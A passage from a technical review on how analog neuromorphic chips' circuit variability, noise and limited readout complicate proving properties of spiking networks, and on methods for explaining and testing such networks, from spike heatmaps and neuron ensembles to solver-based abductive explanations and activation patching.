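| 0.8 | 22.0 ms | 1.4 ms |
| 0.9 | 27.7 ms | 1.6 ms |
| 1.0 | 35.8 ms | 1.7 ms |
| 1.1 | 49.7 ms | 1.9 ms |
| 1.2 | never | 2.1 ms |

With the weaker drive, a threshold 10% too high delays the spike by 39%, and one 20% too high prevents it. The potential climbs more and more slowly as it nears 1.2, so a small increase in the threshold can cause a long delay. An error in the time constant has less effect, since a 10% error changes the spike time by only 10%.

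Suppose the thresholds of the 256 neurons in a core follow a normal distribution around 1. If their standard deviation is 10%, about 6 neurons have a threshold above 1.2 and never fire under the weaker drive. If it is 20%, about 41 never fire. The remaining neurons would all fire together in the ideal model, but they fire at different times on the chip, so a proof must cover many more spike orders.

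With the stronger drive, the same errors in the threshold move the spike by less than half a millisecond. *Reliability of Event Timing in Silicon Neurons* (2021) argues on related grounds that variability and noise in analog neurons need not be a problem. The paper repeats in silicon an experiment on biological neurons, finds that spike times can be reliable even though the circuits vary, and attributes this reliability to the threshold itself. A network whose neurons always cross their thresholds steeply should therefore be easier to verify than one whose neurons hover just below them.

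### Sums that depend on the order of their terms

BrainScaleS-2 can also run conventional neural networks, in a mode without spiking neurons. Its main task in this mode is to compute sums of products, a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …, where each a is an input and each b a weight. The chip represents each product as a pulse of current. The weight sets the pulse's strength and the input sets its duration, so the pulse's charge is proportional to their product. The pulses arrive one after another, a capacitor in the neuron circuit collects their charge, and a converter turns the final voltage into an 8-bit number.

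In mathematics, the order of the terms makes no difference to the sum. Kuhn, Klein and Fröning (2023), in *On the Non-Associativity of Analog Computations*, gave the chip the same terms in different orders and got clearly different results. One cause is leakage. If the capacitor loses 10% of its charge between two pulses, charges of 1 and 0.5 add up to

0.9 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.40

in that order and to

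0.9 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.45

in the reverse order. Another cause is saturation. Several strong pulses in quick succession pull down the voltage of an input line, and if the line has not recovered when the next pulse arrives, the wrong amount of charge reaches the capacitor. The circuits that generate the pulses also differ from one another, so the contribution of a term depends on its position in the list.

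Kuhn and colleagues then tested how much this matters for a network that recognizes spoken keywords. They built two software models of the chip, each with one small neural network for each of the 256 neuron circuits they modelled. Both learned to predict the chip's sums from measurements, but one received the terms in their true order and the other in shuffled order. Keyword networks trained with the true-order model reached 53.4% accuracy on the real chip, compared with 44.5% for those trained with the shuffled-order model. Training on the chip itself gave about 70%, so even the better model missed something important. Kuhn and colleagues suspect that it missed effects that change over time.

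The results of digital arithmetic can also depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in the standard double-precision format with downward rounding, where 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 but 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1. The first calculation loses the 1 because the format cannot represent 2^53 + 1. The paper warns that many verifiers overlook such effects. In principle, though, a verifier that knows the order of operations can work out every digital result to the last bit, because the rounding rule is exact and public.

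Ordinary program verification assumes that each operation follows fixed rules, regardless of what the program did before. The result of an addition, for example, depends only on the two numbers and the rounding rule. A verifier can therefore prove facts about small pieces of a program and combine them. On the analog chip, the result of an addition also depends on which pulses came before, how long ago they came, and which circuits sent them. A fact proved for an addition on its own may be false when it follows a burst of strong inputs. The verifier therefore has to model the whole sequence of pulses and their timing, using equations that nobody knows exactly.

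Some dependence on input order is intended in a spiking network, because the leak is part of the LIF model and a proof about that model already accounts for it. The model does not include saturation or differences between pulse generators. Kuhn and colleagues measured these only in the non-spiking mode, but spiking networks on the chip use the same synapse circuits and probably have similar errors.

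### Calibration and training with the chip in the loop

Calibration corrects each circuit separately. To calibrate a time constant, for example, Schmitt and colleagues stepped a neuron's control setting through a range of values, measured the time constant at each one, and fitted a curve that gave the setting needed for any desired time constant. Wunderlich and colleagues report that individual calibration reduced deviations from the target to below 5%. Weis and colleagues reduced the variation in input strength on BrainScaleS-2 to 7%.

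This method needs a separate setting for each neuron, which DYNAP-SE lacks. Quintana and colleagues calibrated one neuron on the chip and accepted that the others would differ from it by up to 20%. Calibration also cannot remove temporal noise, because there is no constant error to correct.

Small errors in individual neurons can still considerably reduce a network's accuracy. Schmitt and colleagues trained a spiking network in software to recognize five handwritten digits, then transferred its weights to the calibrated hardware. Accuracy fell from 97% to 72%. The variation left after calibration probably explains much of the loss. The threshold varied by only 0.5%, but the resting potential varied by 10% around −40 millivolts, or about 4 millivolts. The threshold was only 2.5 millivolts above the resting potential, so some neurons may have rested above their threshold.

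The remedy was to continue training with the chip in the loop. In each step, the chip runs the network on a batch of images, and a computer records how often each neuron fires, uses these rates to calculate new weights, and writes them to the chip. This adjusts the weights to the chip's physical neurons. Weis and colleagues obtained similar results with two non-spiking networks that recognize all ten digits.

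| Network | In software | On the calibrated chip | After training in the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking, five digits (Schmitt and colleagues) | 97% | 72% | 95% |
| Convolutional, ten digits (Weis and colleagues) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 98.0% |
| Fully connected, ten digits (Weis and colleagues) | 97.4% | 92.5% | 96.3% |

Training can replace much of the calibration. Weis and colleagues undid the calibration of the neurons in their fully connected network, which greatly reduced its accuracy. One pass through the training images restored accuracy to 96.1%, nearly the same as with calibration.

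The method is still in use. In *Mixed-signal implementation of feedback-control optimizer for single-layer Spiking Neural Networks*, Haag, Metzner and colleagues (2026) trained a network on DYNAP-SE to tell apart the three regions of a yin-yang symbol. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 63% for a simulated version. A conventional single-layer network gets 66%, so the low score comes from the simple network, not the chip.

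These results help users of the chips more than they help a verifier. Schmitt and colleagues point out that their training procedure did not explicitly use the exact parameters of the neurons and synapses. It restored the accuracy without determining those values, which a proof would need. The accuracy is also an average over test images, and temporal noise may still change how the chip classifies a given image from run to run.

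The chip can also do the learning itself, through plasticity. Wunderlich and colleagues had a BrainScaleS-2 prototype with 32 neurons learn a simplified version of the video game Pong. The network's output determined where the paddle moved, and a reward signal strengthened the synapses whose activity led to good moves. The weights adapted to how easily each neuron fired. However, a learning rule can correct only errors it can detect. *Demonstrating Hybrid Learning in a Flexible Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2016) gives the example of the sensors that measure spike timing at each synapse. A rule that relies only on an inaccurate sensor cannot detect the sensor's error. A reward signal can help because it provides separate information about the system's performance.

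### Averaging over many neurons

A third remedy is to replace each neuron with a group and average their outputs. If the errors of n neurons are independent, the error of their average is smaller by a factor of √n. If each neuron varies by 20%, the average of 16 neurons varies by 5%. Reducing the variation to 1% would take 400 neurons, more than a DYNAP-SE core contains.

Haag and colleagues used ten neurons for each unit of their network, which would leave room for about 100 units on the whole chip. Krause and colleagues built an experimental heart pacemaker on DYNAP-SE from groups of 16 excitatory and 4 inhibitory neurons. A group counted as active when its combined activity crossed a threshold, which they set too high for stray spikes from single neurons to reach. Using groups could also make verification easier, because a proof would need to show only that enough neurons in the group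 fire, not which ones.

Averaging does not remove errors that the neurons share, such as those from a change in temperature. It also does not always give the ideal neuron's value. In the first-spike example, neurons with thresholds of 0.9 and 1.1 fire at 27.7 and 49.7 milliseconds under the weaker drive. Their average is 38.7 milliseconds, while the ideal neuron fires at 35.8. A larger group with the same mix of thresholds would have the same bias. Averaging firing rates also discards the exact times of individual spikes, so it does not suit networks that encode information in those times.

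### Variability as a resource

Some researchers want to use the differences between neurons instead of removing them. *Input-dependent Neuromodulation Enhances Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) reports variation of up to 20% on DYNAP-SE and notes that it can help shape a computation. Temporal noise was also useful in the Pong experiment, because it occasionally made the network try a different move, and the reward then showed whether that move was better.

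The first-spike example shows how mismatch can carry information. Three identical neurons that receive the same drive fire together, so the second and third spikes add no information. Neurons with thresholds of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 fire over 22 milliseconds under a drive of 1.2, but almost together under a drive of 12. The gaps between their spikes therefore indicate the strength of the drive, even if its start time is unknown.

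Costa and De Luca (2025), in *Continuous signal sparse encoding using analog neuromorphic variability*, used the mismatch between analog neurons to encode signals. They sent signals of various shapes to groups of 16 or 128 neurons on DYNAP-SE chips and recorded at most one spike per neuron. A linear formula then estimated the parameters describing each signal from the relative spike times. The average correlation between the true and estimated values was 0.94. When they made the neurons more alike by giving them the same synaptic weights, the estimates became worse but kept more than 60% of their original quality, because mismatch still made the neurons different.

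Calibration usually aims to bring every neuron closer to the standard model, which could make such a network perform worse. A verifier would also have to treat the mismatch as part of the design, because a proof that assumed identical neurons would describe a network that cannot do the job.

### Knowledge tied to one chip

Training in the loop fits the weights to the errors of particular circuits, and those errors differ on the next chip. Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1.1 instead of 1. To make it fire at the intended 35.8 milliseconds, training raises its drive from 1.2 to 1.32. Someone then copies the weights to a second chip, where the corresponding neuron has a threshold of 0.9. It now fires at

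20 · ln(1.32 / 0.42) = 22.9 milliseconds

Without the adjustment it would have fired at 27.7 milliseconds, so the correction for the first chip has made the second one worse.

How much accuracy a network loses when it is moved to another chip depends on how it was trained. *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023) tested such transfers on non-spiking chips that store weights in memristors, devices with adjustable electrical resistance. Networks trained by ordinary methods lost much of their accuracy, while networks whose training had included the memristor hardware lost less than 2% because they had learned to tolerate errors in the stored weights. Wunderlich and colleagues could transfer hyperparameters, the general settings of the learning process, from one BrainScaleS-2 chip to another, and each chip could then learn its own weights.

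Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for systems whose knowledge cannot be separated from their hardware. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, Kleiner (2024) writes that Hinton had in mind learning that uses unknown properties of one particular device. The learned values are useful only on that device, so the computation "dies with the hardware". An ordinary program is immortal in this sense because any suitable computer can run a copy. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) presents mortality as a trade-off for efficiency, since hardware that computes with its own physics saves energy, but manufacturing differences between devices affect the computation.

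Kleiner defines a computation as immortal if it consists of standard operations that a whole class of hardware can carry out, such as processor instructions. A proof about a program relies on the same standard operations, so it applies to every computer that implements them correctly. Weights tuned to one analog chip have no such shared set of operations for a proof to rely on.

Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea of mortal computation. It could be an ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer does not fully know, or it could go beyond what any ordinary program can do. Mismatch, leakage and saturation do not require the second reading, because they follow from familiar circuit physics. Mortality also seems to be a matter of degree, since the networks of Weis and colleagues kept more than 92% accuracy on the chip before any retraining there. If the first reading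 is right, someone who measured a chip closely enough could describe its computation and prove things about it, but the proof would hold only for that chip, and only while its circuits stayed within the measured limits.

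## What can an inspector read from a running chip, and what do the readings explain?

Proving things about an analog chip requires a detailed description based on measurements, and the chip's readout circuits limit what can be measured. The same limits apply when an inspector wants to explain why a network gave a certain answer, which also requires a method for interpreting the recordings.

### What the readout circuits deliver

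BrainScaleS-1, the predecessor of BrainScaleS-2, is built from uncut silicon wafers 20 centimetres across. Each wafer holds 384 chips, each with 512 analog neuron circuits. *From Clean Room to Machine Room* (Schmidt, Montes and colleagues, 2023) reports that digital circuits collect the spikes and that every synapse keeps its weight as a 4-bit number in ordinary memory. The membrane voltage is the only analog property of a neuron that an inspector can record directly. The readout system digitizes 12 of these voltages at a time, one for every 16,384 neuron circuits on the wafer. The group has developed a newer system that digitizes 96 at a time.

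Researchers have to infer the other analog properties from voltage recordings. To find a neuron's refractory period, for example, Schmidt and colleagues set its resting potential above its threshold so that it fires continuously. They then subtract the interval between spikes at the shortest refractory setting from the interval at every other setting. If the intervals are 3 and 5 microseconds, the refractory period at the longer setting is 2 microseconds. This method assigns the shortest setting a refractory period of zero, even if the circuit needs a moment to recover.

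Besides the stored weight, a synapse's strength depends on a scaling factor for its whole row of synapses, an analog reference value, and unwanted capacitances in the circuit. Measuring all the combinations for every neuron through 12 channels would take too long, so the group measured a sample and derived one average conversion for the wafer. Individual neurons deviate considerably from this average, so an inspector who reads an exact weight of 9 can still only roughly estimate its effect.

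The largest network in the paper is a chain of 190 groups with 19,000 neurons, each made from four circuits. Recording every neuron's membrane voltage once would take at least 1,584 runs. Because temporal noise makes each run slightly different, the combined traces would not describe any state the chip was actually in. Schmidt and colleagues note that researchers can examine individual neurons by hand in a short chain of 750 neurons, but not in larger experiments.

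BrainScaleS-2 gives much better access, since it can digitize the voltages of all 512 neurons. Pehle and colleagues took an 8-bit sample of each voltage every 2 microseconds, which for the full chip produces

512 × 8 × 500,000 ≈ 2 billion bits per second

At that rate, the 512-mebibyte recording memory fills in about two seconds, although Pehle and colleagues put the limit at four seconds. Spikes need far less space. Each takes 24 bits, and all 512 neurons together produce about 0.12 billion bits per second at a typical firing rate for this accelerated chip.

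The timing of the samples also limits what an inspector can learn. The two microseconds between samples on this chip correspond to about 2 milliseconds in a living neuron, long enough for the potential to change noticeably. The chip also time-stamps spikes and voltages with different clocks, which Pehle and colleagues could align only approximately. So an inspector may not be able to tell whether a small rise in voltage came just before or just after a particular spike.

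| | BrainScaleS-1 wafer | BrainScaleS-2 chip | Software simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron circuits | 196,608 | 512 | limited by memory |
| Potentials recorded at once | 12, or 96 with the newer readout | 512 | all |
| Stored weights | 4 bits | 6 bits | full precision |
| Exact repeat of a run | no | no | yes |

An inspector can also restart a software simulation from any saved step and get the same run again, if the program saves any random numbers it used.

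### Heatmaps from the intervals between spikes

Even a complete recording is only a long list of numbers, so explaining a network's decisions from it requires a further method. *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals* (Kim and Panda, 2021) introduced one of the first such methods for deep spiking networks, the Spike Activation Map. It produces a heatmap of the input image that shows where the network's activity was concentrated.

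Grad-CAM, a common tool for conventional networks, produces such heatmaps from the derivatives of the network's output. Spiking networks lack useful derivatives because of their thresholds. Kim and Panda tried Grad-CAM with the smooth approximation that researchers use to train spiking networks, but the approximation's errors accumulated from layer to layer and blurred the heatmap. Their own method uses only the spikes. It relies on an observation from neuroscience that spikes in quick succession carry more information because together they are more likely to make the next neuron fire.

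The heatmap for time step t takes four steps to calculate:

1. For each earlier spike of a neuron, at time s, calculate exp(−γ(t − s)), where γ determines how quickly old spikes lose importance.
2. Add these values to get the neuron's contribution score.
3. Set the score to zero if the neuron does not spike at step t.
4. Add the scores of all the neurons in the chosen layer that respond to the same place in the image.

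Suppose γ is 0.5 and two neurons spike now. The first also spiked one and two steps ago, so its score is e^(−0.5) + e^(−1) = 0.97. The second also spiked eight and ten steps ago, so its score is e^(−4) + e^(−5) = 0.025. Both have spiked three times, but the first brightens its part of the heatmap about 39 times as much.

Kim and Panda tested the method on an 11-layer network that sorts small photographs into 200 classes. They trained one version directly as a spiking network and converted another from a conventional network. The first used 30 time steps per image and the second used 500. In the directly trained version, the heatmap of a lion highlighted details such as the eyes and nose at the fourth layer and the whole face at the eighth. The converted version's heatmaps sometimes highlighted only part of an object, and the one for a picture of a bird highlighted the wrong region.

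Kim and Panda scored the heatmaps by comparing them with Grad-CAM heatmaps from a conventional network, using the time step at which the two agreed best. A preprint of the study, *Visual Explanations from Spiking Neural Networks using Interspike Intervals*, also reports that raising the neurons' decay factor from 0.7 to 0.9, which made their membrane potentials decay more slowly, reduced the disagreement in the fourth layer from 0.68 to 0.61 and increased classification accuracy from 47.5% to 56.6%.

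This comparison is weak evidence that the heatmaps explain the spiking network's decisions. The reference heatmap comes from a different network, and two heatmaps may agree only because both highlight the most conspicuous object. Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch (2023), in *Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks*, point out that Kim and Panda validated their method only against Grad-CAM. They add that an activity map shows which regions excite a layer most, and these may not be the regions that contribute most to the output. They removed the pixels or spikes that each method ranked most important and measured how the network's performance changed. By this test, their own methods, which do use approximate derivatives, did better than the existing ones.

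The Spike Activation Map also does not use the synaptic weights. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero cannot affect the answer, but it brightens the heatmap as much as an influential neuron with the same spikes. *Feature Attribution Explanations for Spiking Neural Networks* (Nguyen, Nauta and colleagues, 2023) addressed this by multiplying each neuron's score by its weights, layer by layer, up to the output. One version of the method also counts each missing spike as a small negative contribution. In a layer of 100 neurons, a missing spike counts one hundredth as much as a spike at the same moment.

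In one test, Nguyen and colleagues used a simple task in which the combined readings of two on-off sensors determined the class. They knew the correct reasoning in advance, so they could check whether the explanations matched it. They report that their method picked out a small set of relevant inputs, and that counting missing spikes improved the explanations.

Taking the weights into account is harder on an analog chip, though. An inspector could compute the Spike Activation Map from recorded spikes alone. The weighted method also needs the weights and the membrane potentials of the output layer, and on BrainScaleS-1 the stored weights only approximate the physical synaptic strengths.

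### Ensembles of neurons as the unit of explanation

A more recent approach looks for groups of neurons that tend to fire together. In *Rare Events, Real Signals*, Papadopouli and colleagues (2026) adapted it from their research on the mouse visual cortex and applied it to a simulated spiking network with 11.2 million parameters. The network sorts images into 100 classes with 72% accuracy.

They showed the network 10,000 test images for four time steps each, giving 40,000 steps for each recorded neuron. Recording all the neurons would have been too demanding, so in most layers they sampled about 8,000 from the centre of the image. They excluded the roughly 9.5% that almost never fired. For each remaining neuron, they measured how strongly its spikes correlated with those of every sampled neuron in the previous layer.

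Two neurons may fire together by chance, so the researchers shifted the spike records in time 150 times and recalculated the correlations. They kept a pair only if its real correlation was more than four standard deviations above the average of its shifted correlations. Between 7% and 14% of pairs passed, depending on the layer. A neuron's functional ensemble is the set of neurons in the previous layer that passed this test with it.

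They then counted how many members of an ensemble fired at the same step and compared this with how often the target neuron fired. For many neurons, the probability of firing stayed close to zero until enough members fired together, then rose roughly linearly. The rise began only in about the largest 8% of these joint events, when roughly 5 to 16% of the ensemble was active. In the last layer, large joint events were also the ones in which a neuron's firing reliably indicated the image's class.

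Knowing which members fired, rather than just how many, improved predictions of the target neuron only slightly. If this holds more widely, inspectors could use a single count instead of hundreds of separate spike records.

The pattern does not fit every neuron. Papadopouli and colleagues tested whether the response curves were stable across different sets of images, but they left out neurons whose curves the simple formula fitted poorly. This removed 11 neurons in the last layer they examined and 5,946 in a middle layer, most of those sampled there. The curves of the remaining neurons were stable.

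Shuffling the weights within each layer erased what the network had learned but hardly changed the share of correlated pairs in the early and middle layers. The characteristic response curve disappeared, and the deeper layers no longer formed coherent ensembles. Correlations alone are therefore poor evidence that a group of neurons does something the network learned to do.

An ensemble can also include neurons that have no direct connection to the target. For example, two neurons may fire together because both respond to fur, even though neither influences the other. Papadopouli and colleagues acknowledge that clarifying what an ensemble does will require causal experiments, in which someone changes its activity and observes the effect.

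The method needs only spikes, so in principle it suits mixed-signal chips, but nobody in this study ran the network on one. In the simulation, two neurons count as firing together if they spike in the same time step. An analog chip has no time steps, so an inspector would have to decide how close in time two spikes must be to count as simultaneous, and different choices could produce different ensembles.

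### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502 processor from early home computers and game consoles. They simulated its 3,510 transistors while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which gave them a complete record of every transistor. No mixed-signal chip or brain provides such a record.

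Some of their results could be mistaken for discoveries about the processor. For instance, the activity of a few transistors was strongly related to the brightness of the pixel the processor had just drawn, much as neurons in the visual system respond to brightness, but these transistors do not represent brightness in any useful sense.

Jonas and Kording also disabled the transistors one at a time. About 1,560 had no effect on the three games when disabled, and another 1,560 or so each stopped all three. Some stopped only one game. Transistors carry out simple operations, such as part of an addition, and one game may depend on an operation that another does not need, so it would be misleading to call these "Donkey Kong transistors". The methods detected some real features, including the clock signal, but did not reveal how the processor is organized into parts such as registers and adders.

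The study gives reason for caution about heatmaps and ensembles, which rely on similar statistics. A pattern can be real, statistically significant and based on complete data without showing what a component does.

Engineers understand the 6502 microprocessor very well because they know its design. The designers of BrainScaleS-2 likewise know what each circuit is for and how spikes travel between circuits. If someone has also designed the network by hand, as Krause and colleagues did with their pacemaker, an inspector can check whether each group of neurons fires when the design requires it.

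In a trained network, by contrast, the weights come from training, and no document records what each hidden neuron is for. Knowing the chip's design is then like having the processor's circuit diagram without the program for Donkey Kong. The diagram explains how the processor adds numbers, but not why the player's character jumps.

A method that fails on the 6502 might work better on a spiking network, because a processor follows a central clock and can fail completely if one transistor breaks, whereas a trained network often spreads its work over many neurons. Tests on networks with known reasoning, such as the sensor task of Nguyen and colleagues, can check this more directly.

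### The same rhythm from different circuits

An inspector can be misled by working backward from a chip's activity to the analog values that nobody can record directly. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) demonstrated this problem in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*. They studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating sequence of activity that controls muscles in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model with different combinations of neuron properties and synaptic strengths.

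About 2% of the versions produced rhythms within the range that biologists had measured in living lobsters. Some of these circuits had nearly indistinguishable rhythms but very different parameters. For example, a synapse could be weak in one circuit and strong in another if other properties compensated for the difference.

Two LIF neurons, each with a threshold of 1 and a reset to 0 after each spike, show the same effect on a small scale. Neuron A has a time constant of 20 milliseconds and a drive of 1.2, while neuron B has a time constant of 25 milliseconds and a drive of 1.313. Both fire every 35.8 milliseconds, so an inspector cannot tell them apart from a recording of their spikes. If their drives double, A fires every 10.8 milliseconds and B every 12.0. An inspector who saw only the first recording and assumed that B had A's time constant would predict the wrong spike times for B at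 the doubled drive.

The lobster result applies only partly to an engineered chip, because the inspector can read the stored weights and settings and send the chip any input, rather than relying on a single rhythm. Recording the same neuron under several drives would soon distinguish A from B. However, the stored numbers do not determine the effective analog values, and several sets of those values may still fit all the recordings.

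Sometimes the remaining uncertainty is harmless. If a neuron's threshold and all its inputs are 10% larger than intended, it spikes at exactly the same times as the intended neuron, whatever the input pattern, so a proof about its spikes applies to both. For differences that do affect the spikes, a proof would have to cover every set of values that fits the recordings, not just the best fit.

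## Can an explanation of a spiking network be tested or proved?

Heatmaps and ensembles show which neurons were active when a network gave an answer, but not whether those neurons produced it. Researchers can go further by proving from the network's equations that certain inputs guarantee the answer, or by changing something in the network and running it again to see whether the answer changes. They did both with simulated spiking networks in 2026.

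### Inputs that guarantee an answer

An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an input that guarantees the output and contains nothing superfluous. It has to meet three conditions:

1. Every fact in the set is true of the actual input.
2. Together with the network's equations, the facts imply the output, whatever the rest of the input is.
3. Without any one of the facts, the guarantee fails.

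In April 2026, three researchers published a way to compute such explanations for binary spiking networks, in which every weight is 0 or 1. The neurons have no leak, so a neuron's potential is the number of spikes it has received since it last fired. It fires when this number reaches a whole-number threshold. The researchers give each neuron a true-or-false variable for every time step and write an equation that specifies when that variable is true. Together, the equations form a causal model that determines what the network would do on any input. They prove that the model always matches the network's behavior.

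A small network with five inputs, a to e, illustrates the method. All its potentials start at zero. The first hidden neuron receives a, b and c and has a threshold of 2. The second receives c and d and has a threshold of 1. The output neuron receives both hidden neurons and has a threshold of 2. Input e is not connected to anything. If a, b, c and e spike and d is silent, both hidden neurons fire, and so does the output neuron.

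To explain the output spike, we start with all five facts and try to drop each in turn. We can drop a fact if the remaining ones still guarantee the output.

| Fact to drop | Facts that remain | Could the output neuron stay silent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a spikes | b, c and e spike, d is silent | no | drop it |
| b spikes | c and e spike, d is silent | yes, if a and b are both silent | keep it |
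| c spikes | b and e spike, d is silent | yes, if c is silent | keep it |
| d is silent | b, c and e spike | no | drop it |
| e spikes | b and c spike | no | drop it |

The explanation is that b and c spiked. If we had started with b instead of a, we would have dropped b and kept a, and the explanation that a and c spiked would also have been correct. Input b is therefore part of a sufficient set but not necessary, whereas c appears in every explanation because only c made the second hidden neuron fire.

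Stored potentials also matter. If the first hidden neuron had already received one spike in an earlier step, c alone would guarantee the output. An explanation based on the current input therefore holds only for the network's state at that time.

### Results on handwritten digits

The researchers tested the method on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digit images. Each image has 784 pixels, so the search requires 784 checks, one per pixel. In each check, a solver looks for values of the free pixels that would change the output. If there are none, the search drops that pixel.

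The study compared a SAT solver, which accepts only true-or-false constraints, with an SMT solver, which also handles arithmetic. The study used only the SMT solver for a second group of networks, which also had weights of −1.

| Weights | Hidden neurons | Mean time, SAT | Mean time, SMT | Mean pixels in explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 8 | 11.1 hours | 3 minutes | 98 (13%) |
| 0, 1 | 16 | 5.8 hours | 8 minutes | 214 (27%) |
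| 0, 1 | 32 | 10.7 hours | 8 minutes | 164 (21%) |
| −1, 0, 1 | 32 | – | 60 minutes | 280 (36%) |
| −1, 0, 1 | 64 | – | 47 minutes | 432 (55%) |
| −1, 0, 1 | 128 | – | 16 minutes | 437 (56%) |

The SMT solver was faster because it can express a neuron's firing rule as a sum that must reach a threshold. In pure logic, the same rule becomes a list of the sets of inputs large enough to make the neuron fire. For a neuron with 20 inputs and a threshold of 10, that list includes 184,756 sets of the minimum size.

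An explanation with 98 pixels leaves 686 free, so it covers 2^686 images, far more than anyone could test. It resembles a proof of local robustness, except that it allows any change to the free pixels instead of a small change to the whole image. This standard is demanding because most of those images look nothing like a digit. A shorter explanation might be enough if it had to hold only for realistic images. Long explanations are also hard to use, because a person may not recognize any reason in a list of 437 pixels, which is more than half of the picture. The lists include dark pixels as well as bright ones, partly because the method also has to explain why the output neurons for the other digits did not fire.

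The researchers point out that the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of pixels. However, each check is a search through possible inputs, which can take exponential time in the worst case. Binary weights keep this search manageable because every potential is a whole number and rounding errors cannot occur. With a leak and arbitrary weights, a potential would also depend on when each spike arrived, so the solver would have to handle many more possible values. The networks were also small, and those with weights of 0 and 1 had at most 32 hidden neurons and distinguished only three digits. The times in the table do not rise steadily with size, so they don't reliably indicate how long a much larger network would take.

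### Comparison with SHAP

The researchers compared their method with SHAP, a popular tool that scores how much each input feature matters. SHAP uses a sample of inputs and their outputs, but not the network's weights. The researchers counted a pixel as relevant if its score exceeded a chosen threshold. They then checked whether the pixel had any connection to the hidden layer.

| Sample size | Mean computation time | "Relevant" pixels with no connection |
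|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.7 seconds | 57% |
| 100,000 | 38 seconds | 46% |
| 1,000,000 | 174 seconds | 37% |

An unconnected pixel cannot affect the answer, so these are definite errors. An abductive explanation never includes such a pixel, just as the example above dropped input e. But the comparison favours the solver, which has access to the weights, and anyone with the same access could easily remove the unconnected pixels from SHAP's list. The more valuable advantage of an abductive explanation is that its pixels provably guarantee the answer, which a list of scores cannot do.

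### Trying every small change in timing

A larger network can be tested without a solver by running it on every input in a small, precisely defined set. The preprint *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier* (Dikmen, 2026) did this for a network with 3.3 million trainable parameters that recognizes 35 spoken commands. A model of the inner ear first converted the recordings into spikes, and the network receives the number of spikes in each of 140 frequency channels for every 5-millisecond time bin.

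Dikmen chose 100 recordings, two or three for each command, without looking at how the network performed on them. He then moved one count to the bin just before or after it in the same channel and ran the network again. He repeated this for every possible move, an average of 7,251 per recording and 725,070 in all.

| Effect of the move | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Label stays the same | 699,250 | 96.44% |
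| Correct label becomes wrong | 5,157 | 0.71% |
| Wrong label becomes correct | 9,031 | 1.25% |
| Wrong label becomes another wrong label | 11,632 | 1.60% |

For 13 of the 84 recordings that the network originally classified correctly, at least one move caused a misclassification. Five recordings accounted for 93.21% of the harmful moves. Average accuracy, with each recording weighted equally, still rose from 84.00% to 84.54% because helpful moves outweighed harmful ones, so measuring only the average would have missed the damage from these timing changes.

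Random testing would also have missed some of the 13 vulnerable recordings. One of them had a single harmful move among 6,941, so 100 random moves would have a 1.4% chance of including it. A tester who tried 100 random moves on each correctly classified recording would expect to find between seven and eight of the 13. Dikmen also used approximate derivatives to rank the moves and try the most promising first. With the same number of trials, Dikmen found seven or eight, depending on the version of the ranking. Finding all 13 with the best ranking would have taken 73% of the trials needed for the full search.

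For the other 71 correctly classified recordings, the full search amounts to a proof by exhaustion that no single move changes the label. The proof holds only for this trained network when this program runs it on one recording at a time. The search also becomes impractical as soon as the allowed changes grow. Allowing two moves at once would require checking roughly 26 million combinations for a typical recording.

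### Replacing an internal state

Dikmen also recorded the network's internal activity during every run. In 88% of the cases where the label stayed the same, the output of the last processing block still changed, often considerably. Among the moves that changed this output, the size of the change was barely correlated (typically 0.05) with the change in the correct answer's lead over its closest rival.

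To test the effect of internal states directly, Dikmen used activation replacement, also called activation patching. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the network on the original recording and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on the altered recording, but at one chosen point replace the activity with the saved version.
3. Let the rest of the network compute its answer from the replaced activity, and check whether the original label returns.

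Researchers can replace anything from a whole layer to a single neuron, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. Dikmen replaced large parts. The network has an input stage followed by two blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from the whole recording, and a local part, which combines nearby time steps. He tested seven places for each of the 25,820 moves that changed a label.

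The original label always returned when he replaced the full output of the input stage or of either block. This was a check on the procedure, since the rest of the network then receives the same input as in the original run. The four partial replacements are more informative, and the table shows how often they restored the correct label after a harmful move.

| Replaced part | Share of all harmful moves | Average over the 13 recordings |
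|---|---|---|
| Attention, block 1 | 77% | 93% |
| Local, block 1 | 71% | 92% |
| Attention, block 2 | 78% | 91% |
| Local, block 2 | 41% | 79% |

The first column is lower because a few recordings with thousands of harmful moves dominate it. No difference between the attention and local parts was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

A recovery proves that the original activity at that point is sufficient to restore the label, given everything else in the altered run, but not that the part is necessary or that the error began there. Suppose an output neuron has a threshold of 5 and receives 3 units from each of two parts in the original run, but only 2 from each in the altered run. The total falls from 6 to 4, so the neuron stops firing. Restoring either part brings the total to 5 and recovers the spike, so separate experiments on the two parts would each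 seem to have found the responsible one. If the threshold were 6, restoring either part alone would not recover the spike, although both contributed to the failure.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) analyzes mathematically how the effect that activation patching measures for a component also includes its interactions with the states of other components. In a well-studied circuit of the language model GPT-2, these interactions hid the importance of some components and exaggerated that of others. The paper suggests measuring them to identify when the usual ranking of components may be misleading.

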